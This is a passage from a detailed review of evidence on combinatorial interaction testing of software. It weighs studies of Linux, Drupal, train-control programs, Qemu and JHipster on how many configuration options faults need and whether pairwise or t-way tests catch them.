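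Constraints between options made sampling harder. The Linux version in the study had 293,826 constraint clauses. The tool that generated pairwise samples under these constraints used shortcuts and missed some valid pairs. Its samples found only 33 of the 47 faults, compared with 38 for one-option-off. The missed pairs partly explain this result, since a complete pairwise sample would have been certain to include some of the missed faults. The researchers could not generate samples for triples because they ran out of memory on a machine with 120 gigabytes.

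Abal and colleagues cite this study for the claim that one-option-off finds more bugs than pairwise sampling and scales better. The claim about scale is well supported. The claim about bugs holds for Linux and BusyBox once constraints or the build system are taken into account, but not for the full set of 135 faults under the easier conditions. It also doesn't hold for every kind of software. *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017), a study of the web development tool JHipster, found pairwise sampling among the most effective methods and one-option-off very poor.

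Most of these results concern options that interact within one source file, which is not a close match for separately built components. The study's closest match is a set of seven Linux faults that span several files. Looking for them requires choosing configurations for the whole system at once, and Linux has too many options for any of the methods that cover groups of options to do this. One-option-off could do it, with almost 8,000 configurations, and it found all seven faults. Testing just two configurations, one with every option on and one with every option off, found five.

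Pairwise samples are still difficult to construct. Fekete, Keldenich and colleagues (2025) study how to find the smallest set of valid configurations that covers all pairs, and give cars as an example of where the problem arises.

### Modules that different people wrote

Drupal, a framework for building websites, is probably the closest example in this literature to a system of components. Each of its modules has its own directory of code and often its own tests, and many come from outside contributors. All modules for the same Drupal version are meant to work together, and the project treats any incompatibility as a bug.

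Sánchez, Segura and colleagues, in *Variability Testing in the Wild*, treated 47 of these modules as features and collected two years of bug reports. They found 3,392 faults in version 7.23, a total that their abstract mistakenly gives as the number of single-feature faults. Of these faults, 3,232 involved one module, 132 involved two, 25 involved three, and 3 involved four. Interactions thus account for 160 faults, less than 5 percent of the total, and interactions of more than two modules account for less than 1 percent.

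In one report, a user added an automatic rule that displayed a message for each new comment. Every page with a new comment then crashed with a fatal error. Deleting the rule and disabling the Rules module didn't help, and the pages worked again only when the user disabled the Comment module.

The researchers probably undercounted interactions. They searched each module's bug reports for the names of the other modules, which gave 434 candidates, then read these and kept 160. If the person reporting a crash didn't suspect that a second module was involved, the fault would have been counted as a single-module fault. Some candidate reports named as many as nine modules, but none of the faults they kept involved more than four.

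Many of the 160 interactions also involved the same module. Views, which controls how a site displays its content, took part in 51 of them, so a Drupal tester with little time could start with the combinations that include it. The 98-bug collection has no similar starting point, because 139 of the 155 features involved each appear in only one bug.

Garvin and Cohen (2011), in *Feature Interaction Faults Revisited*, point to an error in the other direction. They examined hundreds of faults from two open-source systems and found 28 that looked like interactions between features, but only three met a criterion based on the code itself. The other 25 could have been found without testing for interactions, although trying different configurations made them easier to expose.

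The toy program shows how this can happen. If the dividing function should have accepted zero, its crash appears to need two features, but a test of the function alone would find the defect. If most apparent interactions are like this, tests of small combinations have fewer faults to catch than the counts suggest, because ordinary testing of the parts would remove many of them first. But that would also leave much less evidence about real interactions, and three faults are far too few to show how many features they tend to need.

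### Telephone services and the limits of pairs

Telephone engineers were the first to describe feature interactions as a problem. *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues) gives the classic example. Call forwarding and call waiting each work properly alone, but if a subscriber has both and a call arrives on a busy line, the system enters an undefined state. *Feature-interaction detection based on feature-based specifications* (Apel, von Rhein and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from building automation. After fire control turns on the sprinklers, flood control detects water on the floor and shuts off the supply, so the building burns down.

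Both examples involve two features, and many researchers check only pairs, for a strong practical reason. A system with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs but 2^n − n − 1 sets of two or more. With 50 features, there are 1,225 pairs and about 10^15 sets. Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues list a 2006 case study by Calder and Miller among the work that relies on pairs. Calder and Miller analysed features two at a time against properties written in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold as a system runs.

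Two features may interact badly only when there are more than two users. In an e-mail system that Hall designed, drawing on experience with real systems at AT&T, one feature encrypts messages and another forwards them. The first host sends an encrypted message to a second, which forwards it to a third. If the second host doesn't have the third host's key, it sends the message on in plain text. Only two features interact, but the failure can't occur in a model with only two hosts. Anyone who checks pairs of features therefore also has to argue that the model includes enough users.

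Whether checking pairs is enough for larger sets of features depends on how the features affect one another. Suppose each feature responds to an event with some action or none, its response doesn't depend on which other features are present, and a combination fails exactly when two responses are incompatible. Then every failing combination contains a failing pair, so checking all pairs is enough for any number of features.

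That argument fails if a third feature can change what the other two do. Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues define an interaction as a set of features that together violate the specification, where no smaller group among them already interacts. In a three-way interaction, therefore, all three pairs work.

Repairing conflicts between pairs of features can create a fault that appears only when three are present. A common repair is to add code that turns off one feature in favour of another. Suppose that, on a busy line, call waiting turns off call forwarding, voicemail turns off call waiting, and call forwarding turns off voicemail. With any two of these features, one stays on and takes the call. With all three, each is turned off by another, so no feature handles the call. Testing every pair again after the repairs would not reveal this fault.

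It is less clear how often real features interact in larger groups. Apel and colleagues report preliminary counts in which some Linux code lies inside nested conditions that name as many as 34 options, and many paths through BusyBox exist only when several features are on together. They found far fewer interactions that show in a program's behaviour, such as faults in the GCC compiler and changes in Apache's speed, and these rarely involved many features. They still doubt the usual assumption that most interactions involve only two features. The counts cover a different kind of interaction in each system, so they can't show how many of the larger groups in the code ever lead to a failure.

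## The case against relying on small combinations: experiments in which they missed faults

Bug counts show how many factors it took to trigger the failures that people happened to find. A more direct test is to plant faults in a program, run tests that cover every small combination of settings, and count the faults they miss. In some experiments like this, the tests missed far more faults than the NIST counts would suggest. Critics can use this evidence without showing that the failures involve many factors. If a tester covers every group of four settings and still misses a third of the faults, the method has failed, whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause, because covering larger combinations (raising t) only helps if the missed faults needed more factors to trigger them.

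### The train-control programs

The most damaging result comes from *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues, 2020), which used 37 programs from a train control system developed at Bombardier Transportation in Sweden. The programs have ten inputs and about 1,200 lines of code on average. Each runs on an industrial controller that repeatedly reads the inputs, runs the program and updates the outputs. Engineers write these programs as diagrams of connected blocks, such as AND, "greater than" and timers.

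An engineer who had worked on the programs supplied the range of each input and the constraints between inputs. The researchers used these to generate test sets that covered all pairs, all triples and all groups of four. They also made 1,368 faulty copies of the programs, called mutants, each with one small change applied automatically. For example, an AND block became an exclusive-or, "greater than" became "greater than or equal to", or a constant of 5 became 4 or 6. A test set detected a mutant if the mutant's outputs differed from those of the original program.

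| Groups covered | Mutants detected, mean % | Mutants detected, median % | Branch coverage, mean % | Tests per program, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.3 | 48.4 | 84.1 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 57.2 | 55.5 | 86.6 | 50.5 |
| 4 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 88.3 | 105.8 |

Branch coverage is the share of the program's branches that the tests enter. Going from pairs to groups of four multiplied the number of tests by more than five but raised detection by less than nine percentage points. The researchers had expected tests of triples or more to detect over 90 percent of the mutants. Bombardier's engineers had tested the same programs by hand with an average of 17.5 tests per program.

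The researchers found no statistically significant difference in detection between the three kinds of test set (p = 0.19 for pairs against groups of four). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent between programs, and the statistical test treated the scores for pairs and for groups of four as if they came from unrelated sets of programs. The same 37 programs appear in both, so comparing each program's two scores would have been much more likely to show any real improvement.

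### Did the missed faults need more factors?

Ahmed and colleagues infer that faults may involve more interacting factors than researchers had thought. Their data are compatible with this inference, although they call the result inconclusive. For example, a program might let a train move only if ten conditions all hold, combining them in one AND block. If a mutant negates one of the ten inputs, its output differs from the original's only when the other nine conditions hold. The failure therefore has degree 9, even though the program needs no nested conditions to produce it.

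However, degrees of five or six would not be enough to explain the result. The median pairwise test set had only 8 tests, and two inputs with three values each would have needed at least 9. So a program with a test set of that size had at most one input with more than two values, unless constraints ruled out some pairs. The median test set for groups of four had about 43 tests. If settings combine roughly at random, 43 tests have about a 75 percent chance of including a given combination of five on-off settings, and about a 50 percent chance for six. Tests of groups of four should therefore have caught many mutants of degree five or six by chance. Degree alone would explain the misses only if most mutants needed five or six factors or a large share needed many more.

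The tests may also have missed some mutants for reasons unrelated to degree. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. The researchers didn't know which ones these were and counted them all as missed.

Other faults appear only at a particular input value. A mutant with "greater than or equal to 5" in place of "greater than 5" differs from the original only when the input is exactly 5. This can be a failure of degree 1, but a tester who tries only 0 and 10 will never see it, whatever t is.

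Timing is a third possibility. An on-delay timer turns its output on only after its input has been on for a set time, so a test that changes the input too soon never reaches the logic that depends on the timer. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their programs need the right values at the right times, and cite earlier work in which adding timing information to combinatorial tests improved branch coverage and fault detection.

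The branch coverage suggests that values or timing were at least part of the problem. Tests covering all groups of four should enter every branch that four or fewer of the chosen values can reach, yet in at least one program they entered only half of the branches. High degree is unlikely to explain so many unvisited branches if the train programs even roughly resemble the avionics software that NIST examined, where 99 percent of branch conditions had at most four variables. The tests of groups of four also detected no mutants in at least one program, which would be odd if degree were the only problem, since negating a signal that drives an output should show up in almost any test.

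So the experiment shows that testers can cover all groups of four, using ranges from an engineer who knows the programs, and still miss about 40 percent of the planted faults. It doesn't establish that faults have a higher degree than the interaction rule allows.

NIST cites several studies in which covering groups of four to six factors detected every fault that exhaustive testing had found. These results are compatible with the train-control study's because the studies counted different sets of faults. In NIST's browser experiment, for example, the exhaustive tests used the same chosen values as the covering arrays, so neither could reveal a failure that needed any other value. The train-control study counted every mutant, including those that no combination of the tester's chosen values could reveal.

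### Unsupported configurations of a virtual machine

In a second unfavourable result, pairwise tests seem to have missed more than 80 percent of the failures. Ahmed, Pahim and colleagues (2019), in *Towards an Automated Unified Framework to Run Applications for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tested how Qemu, a program that emulates computers, creates virtual disks. They varied the disk format and the caching method, with five values each, and three other factors with two values each, which makes 200 configurations. They ran 192 scripts on each configuration and treated it as valid only if every script passed.

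The researchers tested all 200 configurations, so they could compare each test set with the full result. The table gives the median failures over repeated runs.

| Groups covered | Configurations tested | Share of all 200 | Failures found | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 13.5% | 425 | 17% |
| 3 | 52 | 26% | 705 | 29% |
| 4 | 108 | 54% | 1,405 | 57% |
| 5 | 200 | 100% | 2,455 | 100% |

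The figure of 2,455 counts failed runs of individual scripts. The researchers call these failures "invalid configurations", but there were only 200 configurations. One fault can cause many failed runs. If one script fails for every disk in the encrypted "luks" format, that fault causes 40 failed runs, one for each configuration with that format. A pairwise test set has to combine the format with each of the five caching methods, so it triggers the fault at least five times. A tester would notice the fault, but up to 35 failures would still be counted in the table as missed. The share of failures found is consistently close to the share of configurations tested, as one would expect when counting failed runs.

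Ahmed and colleagues saw part of this problem and tried to remove failures that smaller combinations already explained. That left 382 of the 2,455 failures, but these are still failed runs and might come from only a few faults. The researchers, who include NIST's Kuhn, say their results differ from those of earlier studies because they were looking for unsupported configurations rather than errors in code.

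This study is therefore weak evidence against using pairwise testing to find faults. It is more relevant to someone who needs to know exactly which configurations work, because a failed test does not by itself show which other configurations to rule out.

### Would random tests do as well?

Another criticism is that a random set of tests might find faults as well as a covering array of the same size. In a controlled experiment, Schroeder, Bolaki and Gopu (2004), in *Comparing the fault detection effectiveness of n-way and random test suites*, found no significant difference in fault detection between random tests and tests that a common algorithm had built to cover combinations of a fixed size. Bach and Schroeder (2006), in *Pairwise Testing*, call the technique "a best practice that isn't". Bach, a software tester, is very fond of combinatorial testing but criticises the hype around pairwise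 testing.

Other experiments favoured combinatorial tests. Ghandehari, Czerwonka and colleagues (2014) described the published results as conflicting and compared the two methods again on the Siemens programs, measuring each method's code coverage, fault detection and stability.

Simple arithmetic explains why random tests and covering arrays perform so similarly. Suppose a failure needs one particular combination of t settings, and each factor has v values. A random test contains that combination with probability 1/v^t, so N random tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/v^t)^N. A covering array for groups of t needs at least v^t tests, and that many random tests would miss the combination with probability at most 1/e, or about 37 percent. A set of random tests as large as the array therefore has at least a 63 percent chance of triggering any given failure of degree t.

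That is the worst case for random testing, which does better as systems grow. Adding factors makes the covering array longer but doesn't change the chance that a random test contains a given combination. For the panel of 34 switches described earlier, eight tests can cover all pairs of settings, and eight random tests have a 90 percent chance of containing any given pair. The array for groups of four has 85 tests, and 85 random tests have a 99.6 percent chance of containing any given combination of four settings.

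*Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing* (Arcuri and Briand, 2012) proves that, if there are no constraints, random testing approaches the effectiveness of combinatorial testing as the number of features increases. It adds that random testing gives a minimum probability of detecting failures of any degree, even when the tester can run only a few tests. A pairwise array doesn't guarantee this. For example, eight random settings of the panel have a 22 percent chance of triggering a given failure that needs five switches.

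Each of these probabilities applies to a single failure, but a tester may want to rule out all failures of low degree. Eight random tests would miss about 225 of the panel's 2,244 pairs of settings. A tester would need about 43 random tests to be 99 percent sure of covering every pair, whereas a covering array needs eight.

Constraints can make random testing much worse. Suppose a feature can be on only when ten other features are also on, and nothing else restricts the choice. There are 1,024 valid configurations with the feature off and one with it on. A tester who picks valid configurations at random will switch the feature on in one test out of 1,025 on average, so hundreds of tests could easily miss a failure caused by that feature alone. A covering array has to include a configuration with the feature on. Each further feature that must be on roughly halves the chance of picking that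 configuration at random, so random testing can do "arbitrarily worse" than combinatorial testing, as Arcuri and Briand put it.

The success of random tests weakens the case for using covering arrays instead, but it fits the interaction rule quite well. Random tests often trigger failures that need two settings and very rarely trigger those that need ten. If most failures needed many settings, random tests and covering arrays would both do badly.

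### How well does coverage predict detection?

In the most recent study, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the share of small combinations a test set covers tracks the number of faults it finds. They used eight open-source programs with 912 faults: 715 mutants in five command-line tools and 197 real faults in BusyBox, Drupal and Linux. Unlike in the train-control study, they removed mutants that behaved like the original program. They then generated more than 270,000 test sets of 2 to 50 tests each, either purely at random or by a random method that spreads the tests out.

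Coverage of triples tracked fault detection more closely than coverage of any other group size from one to six. Even small test sets often cover nearly all pairs, so pair coverage doesn't distinguish good sets from better ones. Groups of four or more are so numerous that small test sets cover very few of them.

But the strength of the relationship varied widely. In purely random test sets that varied all of a program's listed factors, coverage of triples accounted for 89 percent of the variation in fault detection for the text editor sed, 81 percent for Linux, 39 percent for the search tool grep and 25 percent for the build tool make. The figure for grep rose to 95 percent when the tests varied only four fifths of the factors. Even the highest figures must partly reflect the size of the test sets, because larger sets both cover more triples and find more faults.

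These test sets were not covering arrays, so the study can't show how often complete t-way coverage fails. It does show that knowing a tester covered 90 percent of triples helps a lot in predicting the likely result for some programs and very little for others. When the researchers simulated a tester who knew of only some factors, they counted only the faults those factors could reveal, so the figures leave out faults missed because the tester didn't know of a factor.

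### How a covering test set misses a fault it should trigger

A test set with t-way coverage can miss a failure of degree t or less in at least five ways. Raising t does not directly address any of them, although the extra tests may expose the fault by luck.

The tester may never have listed the value that triggers the failure. For example, a shop's program calculates the wrong discount on orders of exactly 100 items, and the tester tries orders of 1, 50 and 500. NIST's answer is the branch check described earlier, which helps only if the program has a separate branch for the missing value.

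NIST also advises testers to keep values per factor below about ten. Going from five values per factor to six roughly doubles the number of tests needed to cover groups of four. Testers therefore have a strong reason to leave values out, and they differ widely on what to include. Qin and colleagues cite three published models of grep with 7, 9 and 15 factors and 0, 83 and 1 constraints respectively, so full pairwise coverage includes a different set of combinations in each model.

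A failure may depend on the order of events. Fögen and Lichter, in *A Case Study on Robustness Fault Characteristics for Combinatorial Testing*, give an example from a new life insurance system. To trigger one failure, a user had to search for a customer, open the customer's details, edit the birthday, press cancel, and edit the birthday again. Of the 434 failures in their study, 38 needed a particular order or timing.

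Fögen and Lichter excluded those 38 before they counted factors, because combinatorial tests vary inputs rather than sequences. Among the 212 failures they considered suitable for combinatorial testing, 162 needed one factor, 40 needed two, 6 needed three and 4 needed four. These failures follow the interaction rule closely, but the rule doesn't cover the 38 they excluded. NIST's basic sequence covering arrays use each event once, so they would catch the birthday failure only if the tester listed the second edit as a separate event.

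One failure, or one rejected input, may also mask another. Fögen and Lichter describe an online checkout with three factors, for which these four tests cover all pairs:

| Payment | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | Express | $500 |
| Bill | Standard | $1 |
| Credit card | Standard | $500 |
| Credit card | Express | $1 |

Suppose the shop requires a minimum order of $25 and refuses payment by bill for orders above $300. It then rejects three of the four orders, so only the third test reaches the code that processes an order. The tests still nominally cover every pair, but none would reveal a fault in express delivery by credit card.

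Error messages can mask one another in the same way. In the insurance system, an unknown title such as a misspelled "Dr" produced a message that the family name was wrong. A test that combined the unknown title with a wrong family name would have seemed to pass. Fögen and Lichter recommend separating valid and invalid tests, with exactly one invalid value or invalid combination in each invalid test. The valid tests must then achieve t-way coverage on their own.

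A constraint may prevent a test from running, for example when the test pairs Linux with a browser that Linux doesn't support, and the other pairs in that test then go untested. Testers usually avoid this by giving the constraints to the tool that generates the array, so that it covers every valid pair in tests that can run. The tester must know the constraints and the tool must be able to handle them. The pairwise tool in the comparison by Medeiros and colleagues could not fully handle the constraints for Linux. If the tester states a constraint too broadly, the tool will also leave out combinations that users can choose.

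Finally, the oracle may miss the failure. For example, a shop may charge twice when a customer combines a voucher with a credit card, but a test that checks only for a confirmation page will still pass. NIST's remedies are the embedded checks and formal models described earlier. Without these, someone has to judge each result, and the work increases with t. Ahmed and colleagues point out in the train-control study that people usually do this judging, and that an array can include combinations the requirements don't cover. For those tests, the engineer must first decide what the correct result would be.

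## Whether recorded failures represent all failures

Most counts of interaction degree start from bug reports. A failure is counted only if someone runs the settings that trigger it, notices that something went wrong and reports it. Developers usually then have to reproduce and fix it, and a researcher has to work out from the report how many conditions it needed. If failures that need many conditions are more likely to be lost at these steps, the counts will underestimate how many conditions failures typically need.

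### How failures drop out of the record

Kuhn and Reilly say that their own data may not represent all failures. Their reports give the conditions that trigger each bug but not how much testing had been done, so testers may have found the easier bugs first. The browser sample also contains only bugs with the status "Verified, Fixed, Critical". A failure that happens once a month on one machine and that no developer can reproduce is unlikely to get that status.

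Abal and colleagues took their 98 bugs from fixes in the projects' histories, and they warn that this favours bugs that people had found, reported and fixed. Users run only a small part of the possible configurations, and developers may not run many more. A compiler would have caught 42 of the 98 bugs if anyone had compiled the right configuration, yet the projects' maintainers had accepted the code. Developers who miss these errors will probably also miss bugs that are harder to detect.

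The researchers' choices added to the bias. They gave low priority to fixes with more than ten changes and to fixes in very complex subsystems, such as the Linux scheduler, and they left out any bug whose execution they could not trace. Their keyword search also depended on developers knowing that a bug involved features. The source file of one Linux Bluetooth driver contains no visible feature conditions, but after preprocessing it has thousands, involving roughly 400 features. A developer fixing a bug there could easily describe it as an ordinary bug.

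Other failures are recorded in too little detail to count the conditions involved. This was true of 233 of the 342 medical device recalls, which Kuhn and Reilly call a serious limitation. Tests of all pairs would have exposed 106 of the remaining 109, or 97 percent. Across all 342 recalls, the share could be anywhere from 31 percent, if such tests would have exposed none of the vague cases, to 99 percent, if they would have exposed all of them. Applying the published 97 percent to all the recalls assumes that vague reports describe the same mix of failures as detailed ones. That may be true, but a manufacturer might write "software error" either because the cause was simple or because nobody could find it.

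Kuhn and Reilly also left out some browser and server reports because they were too vague, described mistakes by the user or, for the server, only named a web page that set off the fault. They don't say how many they left out, but the published server percentages fit a total of 84 or 168 reports, not the 171 they reviewed. So they must have left out at least three server reports, and possibly just over half.

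The mix of recorded bugs also matters. Kuhn and Reilly cite tests of NASA's Remote Agent, a program that planned a spacecraft's operations without human help. Testing all pairs of values found 88 percent of the bugs that affected whether the program reached a correct plan, but only 50 percent of those in its engine interface. A database with few interface bugs would make pairwise testing of such a program look more effective than it is.

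### Reports that make failures look more complex

Some errors go the other way, as in the server reports, where Kuhn and Reilly may have counted settings that did not matter.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code*, describe an Apache bug that they count as involving six options. The program uses a data field when the option RLIMIT_NPROC is on, but declares that field only if at least one of five options is on. One of the five is "RLMIT_NPROC", apparently a misspelling of RLIMIT_NPROC, and this causes the bug. Since nobody would set a misspelt option, the failure needs only five settings, with RLIMIT_NPROC on and the four other options off. Abal and colleagues list an Apache bug of exactly this form, probably the same one, and give it a degree of five.

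Corrections like this support the interaction rule, because removing an irrelevant setting always lowers the degree, as the recount of the 98 bugs showed. But they give no information about failures missing from the record.

### What it means to have seen no seventh factor

If the reports were a random sample, one could calculate how common high-degree failures might still be. Let p be the true share of failures that need more than six factors. The chance that n independent reports include no such failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So if n random reports include none, p is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

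The bound is 2.8 percent for the 109 medical device failures and 0.9 percent for the 329 reports from the NASA data system. Researchers would need three million reports to bring it down to one in a million. The bound also limits only the share of failures, so a system with 1,000 faults could have nine that need more than six factors and still be consistent with the NASA figure.

The calculation depends on every failure being equally likely to be recorded. If failures needing more than six factors are ten times less likely to be recorded than simpler ones, their true share could be as high as 8 percent and still be consistent with the 329 NASA reports. If they are 100 times less likely, it could be as high as 48 percent. The reports can't be used to determine which of these ratios is right.

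Ratios of that size are easy to produce. In the earlier case of 1,000 random tests on factors with ten equally likely values, suppose the program has 100 faults of each degree from 1 to 10, so that 40 percent of its faults need seven or more settings. The testers can expect to find all 200 faults of degrees 1 and 2, about 63 of degree 3, 10 of degree 4 and one of degree 5, and they will probably find none of higher degree. The table compares the cumulative percentages they would record with those in NIST's browser data.

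| Settings needed, at most | All faults in the imaginary program | Faults found in 1,000 tests | Real browser bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 37 | 28.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 73 | 76.1 |
| 3 | 30 | 96 | 95.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 99.6 | 97.2 |
| 5 | 50 | over 99.9 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 60 | about 100 | 100 |

The testers would have found about 274 faults and concluded from the 3/n rule that at most 1.1 percent need more than six settings, when the true figure is 40 percent. Real programs are very unlikely to look like this, since programmers seldom write conditions with so many variables. Still, testers would see a curve like the browser's whether high-degree faults were rare or common, so the curve alone can't establish that they are rare.

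Heavy use provides better evidence. If people ran the imaginary program 100 million times with random settings, they would trigger practically every fault of degree 7 and 63 percent of faults of degree 8. The network security software in NIST's data had hundreds of millions of users, and none of its recorded failures needed more than five conditions. This supports the rule, but less strongly than the number of users suggests, because most users leave most settings alone, so 100 million users may try far fewer than 100 million combinations. A failure of degree 7 is also recorded as one only if someone diagnoses it.

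A list of known failures may not include every failure. Kuhn and colleagues tested a network simulator with 31,457,280 possible configurations. Their 752 tests, which covered all groups of four parameters, found 14 configurations that caused a deadlock. They divide 14 by 31 million and get a rate of less than one in two million, which would be right only if the tests had found every deadlock. Their random tests suggest that the rate is much higher. Sets of 752 random tests found between 10 and 13 deadlocks on average, a rate of 1.3 to 1.8 percent. At that rate, more than 400,000 configurations would deadlock.

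They also point out that an attacker looking for a deadlock is much more likely to find one than a user is to come across one by accident. Even a perfectly random sample of past failures would therefore not represent the failures an attacker could cause.

### Every configuration of JHipster

One way to avoid this problem is to test every configuration. *Test them all, is it worth it?* reports doing this for JHipster, a program that generates web applications from a user's choice of database, build tool, login method and other options. Two researchers spent four months building a system that could generate, build and test any configuration. It then ran on 80 machines for four nights. Of the 26,256 configurations, 9,376 (35.7 percent) failed.

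To find the causes, they looked for combinations of options that failed in every configuration containing them. Six faults account for 9,134 of the failures. Five involve two options, and one involves four: the MariaDB database, a single-piece ("monolithic") application, no search engine, and deployment with the packaging tool Docker. The fault that caused the most failures, 3,519, was a missing dependency when MariaDB was combined with the build tool Gradle.

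The researchers did not search for combinations of more than four options. They examined the remaining 242 failures by hand and attributed them to the network and the testing tools. A separate fault involving more than four options is therefore unlikely, although one could have gone unnoticed in configurations that already failed for another reason.

Overlapping faults can also make a fault's degree look too low. One two-option fault involves a login service called UAA and a cache called Ehcache, and the researchers describe it as occurring when users deploy without Docker. But UAA with Docker always failed because of a different fault, so UAA with Ehcache would always fail even if the cache fault occurred only without Docker. In that case, the cache fault's degree would be three.

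Testing "every configuration" of JHipster also had limits. JHipster's options allow 162,508 configurations, but the researchers left out Oracle databases and applications with only a client or only a server. Their tests ran an average of 45 percent of the Java lines and 32 percent of the JavaScript lines. The tests would have caught an application that didn't build, but could have missed one that gave wrong answers without reporting an error.

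With the full results, the researchers could check what each way of choosing configurations would have found. The fractions in the table are averages over repeated samples.

| Method | Configurations | Faults found, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The JHipster team's own selection | 12 | 0 |
| Each option at least once | 8 | 2 |
| All pairs | 41 | 5 |
| All triples | 126 | 6 |
| All groups of four | 374 | 6 |
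| Random | 12 | 2.7 |
| Random | 41 | 4.5 |
| Random | 126 | 5.3 |
| Random | 374 | 5.6 |
| As different from one another as possible | 12 | 2.8 |
| As different from one another as possible | 41 | 4.7 |
| One option off at a time | 34 | 2.4 |
| One option on at a time | 34 | 3.1 |
| Most options on, then most off | 2 | 0.7 |

Pairwise testing found all five two-option faults, as guaranteed, but missed the one that involved four options. The tests of triples caught that fault by chance.

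The first row is the most relevant to bug databases. The team chose its 12 configurations partly from data on which options people used, and all 12 worked. Twelve configurations picked at random would all have worked only about once in 200 tries. Popular configurations were therefore much less likely to fail than the rest, as one would expect if developers hear about and fix the failures that many users encounter. Fewer than 20 percent of installations used Gradle, which may be why a fault that broke every combination of Gradle and MariaDB got into a stable release.

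The researchers also ran a small experiment on bug reporting, in which they told nobody about the faults and waited to see how soon JHipster's users and developers would find them. The version they tested came out in mid-August 2016. By 28 September, developers had fixed four of the five two-option faults. The fifth was a known problem in a feature still under trial, and remained unfixed. They fixed the four-option fault last, on 24 November. Since the community eventually knew of all six faults, the researchers conclude that a project's bug reports are a good approximation of its real faults.

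For JHipster, that seems fair. But a count of the faults fixed by October would have included only faults that involved exactly two options. With only one complex fault, this could be a coincidence, but it fits Kuhn and Reilly's worry that people find the easier bugs first.

However, a high degree does not always make a failure rare. The four-option fault caused 1,468 failures, while one of the two-option faults, which involves the MongoDB database and login through social networks, caused only 128. A random sample of 41 configurations has about a 91 percent chance of including a failure from the four-option fault and about an 18 percent chance of including one from the two-option fault. A fault stays out of a bug database because people seldom run the configurations it affects, and degree is only one influence on how often they run them.

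The JHipster result is the best evidence available on one program, but it involves only six faults. If those six are a random sample of faults in similar software, the result is compatible with up to 39 percent of such faults needing more than four options.

### Bugs that tools found before users did

Few programs are small enough to test in every configuration. It takes less work to sample configurations and use software to look for bugs in them. In *Toward Detection and Characterization of Variability Bugs in Configurable C Software* (2019), Mordahl did this for axTLS, which handles encrypted connections and has 84 features, and Toybox, a collection of Unix tools with 316. He generated 1,000 valid configurations of each and ran three static analysers on them, which look for errors in code without running it. He then checked the warnings by hand and worked out which features each real bug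 needed.

This produced 88 bugs, of which 24 occurred regardless of which features were on and 64 depended on the features. Over half of the 64 depended on whether a single feature was on or off. Another 16 were caused by two or more features together, and bugs that required more features were less common. A single configuration with every feature switched on would have revealed all the Toybox bugs.

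The bug reports show the same general pattern, but here users' habits can't explain why complex bugs are rare. The sampling probably doesn't explain it either. If on-off settings combine roughly at random, 1,000 configurations are almost certain to include any given combination of seven settings, and have a 62 percent chance of including any given combination of ten. The analysers are a more likely source of bias. They recognise certain kinds of error, such as the misuse of a pointer, and are better at spotting mistakes within a short stretch of code than failures that build up across a whole program.

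Nguyen and colleagues studied the same systems from which Abal and colleagues had drawn their 98 bugs. Their tool, CoPro, searches for variables and functions that several features share. For example, if one feature's code declares a variable and another's uses it, a configuration with the second feature on and the first off is suspicious. CoPro ranks configurations by their number of potential conflicts so that developers can check the highest-ranked ones first.

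Testing CoPro on known bugs uncovered 17 interaction bugs missing from the database. Twelve were uses of something the program had not declared, two were memory leaks, two were duplicate declarations and one was dead code. The database has 57 interaction bugs, so a careful manual search of the projects' histories left out a substantial number.

Nguyen and colleagues say that some of the 17 involve many features, but they don't give a count by degree, and the examples they describe are simple. One is in the BusyBox command that lists files. The program failed to compile when recursive listing was on and sorting was off, a failure of degree 2 that developers took almost six years to fix. The same function leaked memory whenever recursive listing was off. This second failure needs only one setting, yet developers fixed it about three years after the first.

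These examples weaken the argument that the unrecorded faults must be the complex ones. A fault in a simple combination can go unrecorded for years because nobody runs that combination or nobody notices the fault's effect. CoPro's results are also biased, because it searches mainly for direct conflicts between features that share a variable or function, and so tends to find faults that involve few features. But if many unrecorded faults are simple, then systematically testing small combinations is worthwhile, because it would catch faults that users and developers have missed.

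### What would settle the question

Testing more systems in full, as was done with JHipster, would help most. That took eight person-months of work and 4,376 hours of processor time, which is a lot but feasible. The effort required limits the method to programs with a few dozen options. *Test them all, is it worth it?* cites an attempt to compile more than 42,000 random configurations of the Linux kernel, which took a month of computing and covered a negligible part of the possible configurations. Only 226 of those kernels compiled without a warning.

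For larger systems, researchers could test random valid configurations, then change one setting at a time in each configuration that fails to see which settings the failure needs. This would remove the effect of users' habits and most irrelevant settings, and the 3/n rule would apply to the failures in the sample. Researchers would still learn little about faults that affect very few configurations. For example, a failure that needs 20 on-off settings to have specific values occurs in about one random configuration in a million.

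The evidence also lacks a record of how degrees change as a single product matures. Kuhn and Reilly asked in 2002 whether the degree that testers must cover rises as software moves from development to stable use, and whether it keeps rising with later versions. They could not answer either question from their data. Kacker and Kuhn's model implies that higher-degree faults should make up a growing share of those that remain, because testing removes them more slowly.

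Classifying the failures that people newly report in each version of a product could test whether recorded failures represent all failures. If each factor has about ten equally likely values, a fault that depends on one more setting takes about ten times as much use to find. After a thousandfold increase in use, the most complex failures that people commonly report should involve about three more settings than before, if the program contains such faults. If new reports stop at four or five settings while use keeps growing, there were probably few complex faults to find. If the number of settings keeps rising, NIST's maximum of six would reflect how much testing had been done when researchers counted.

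## Whether counts of conditions carry over to counts of components

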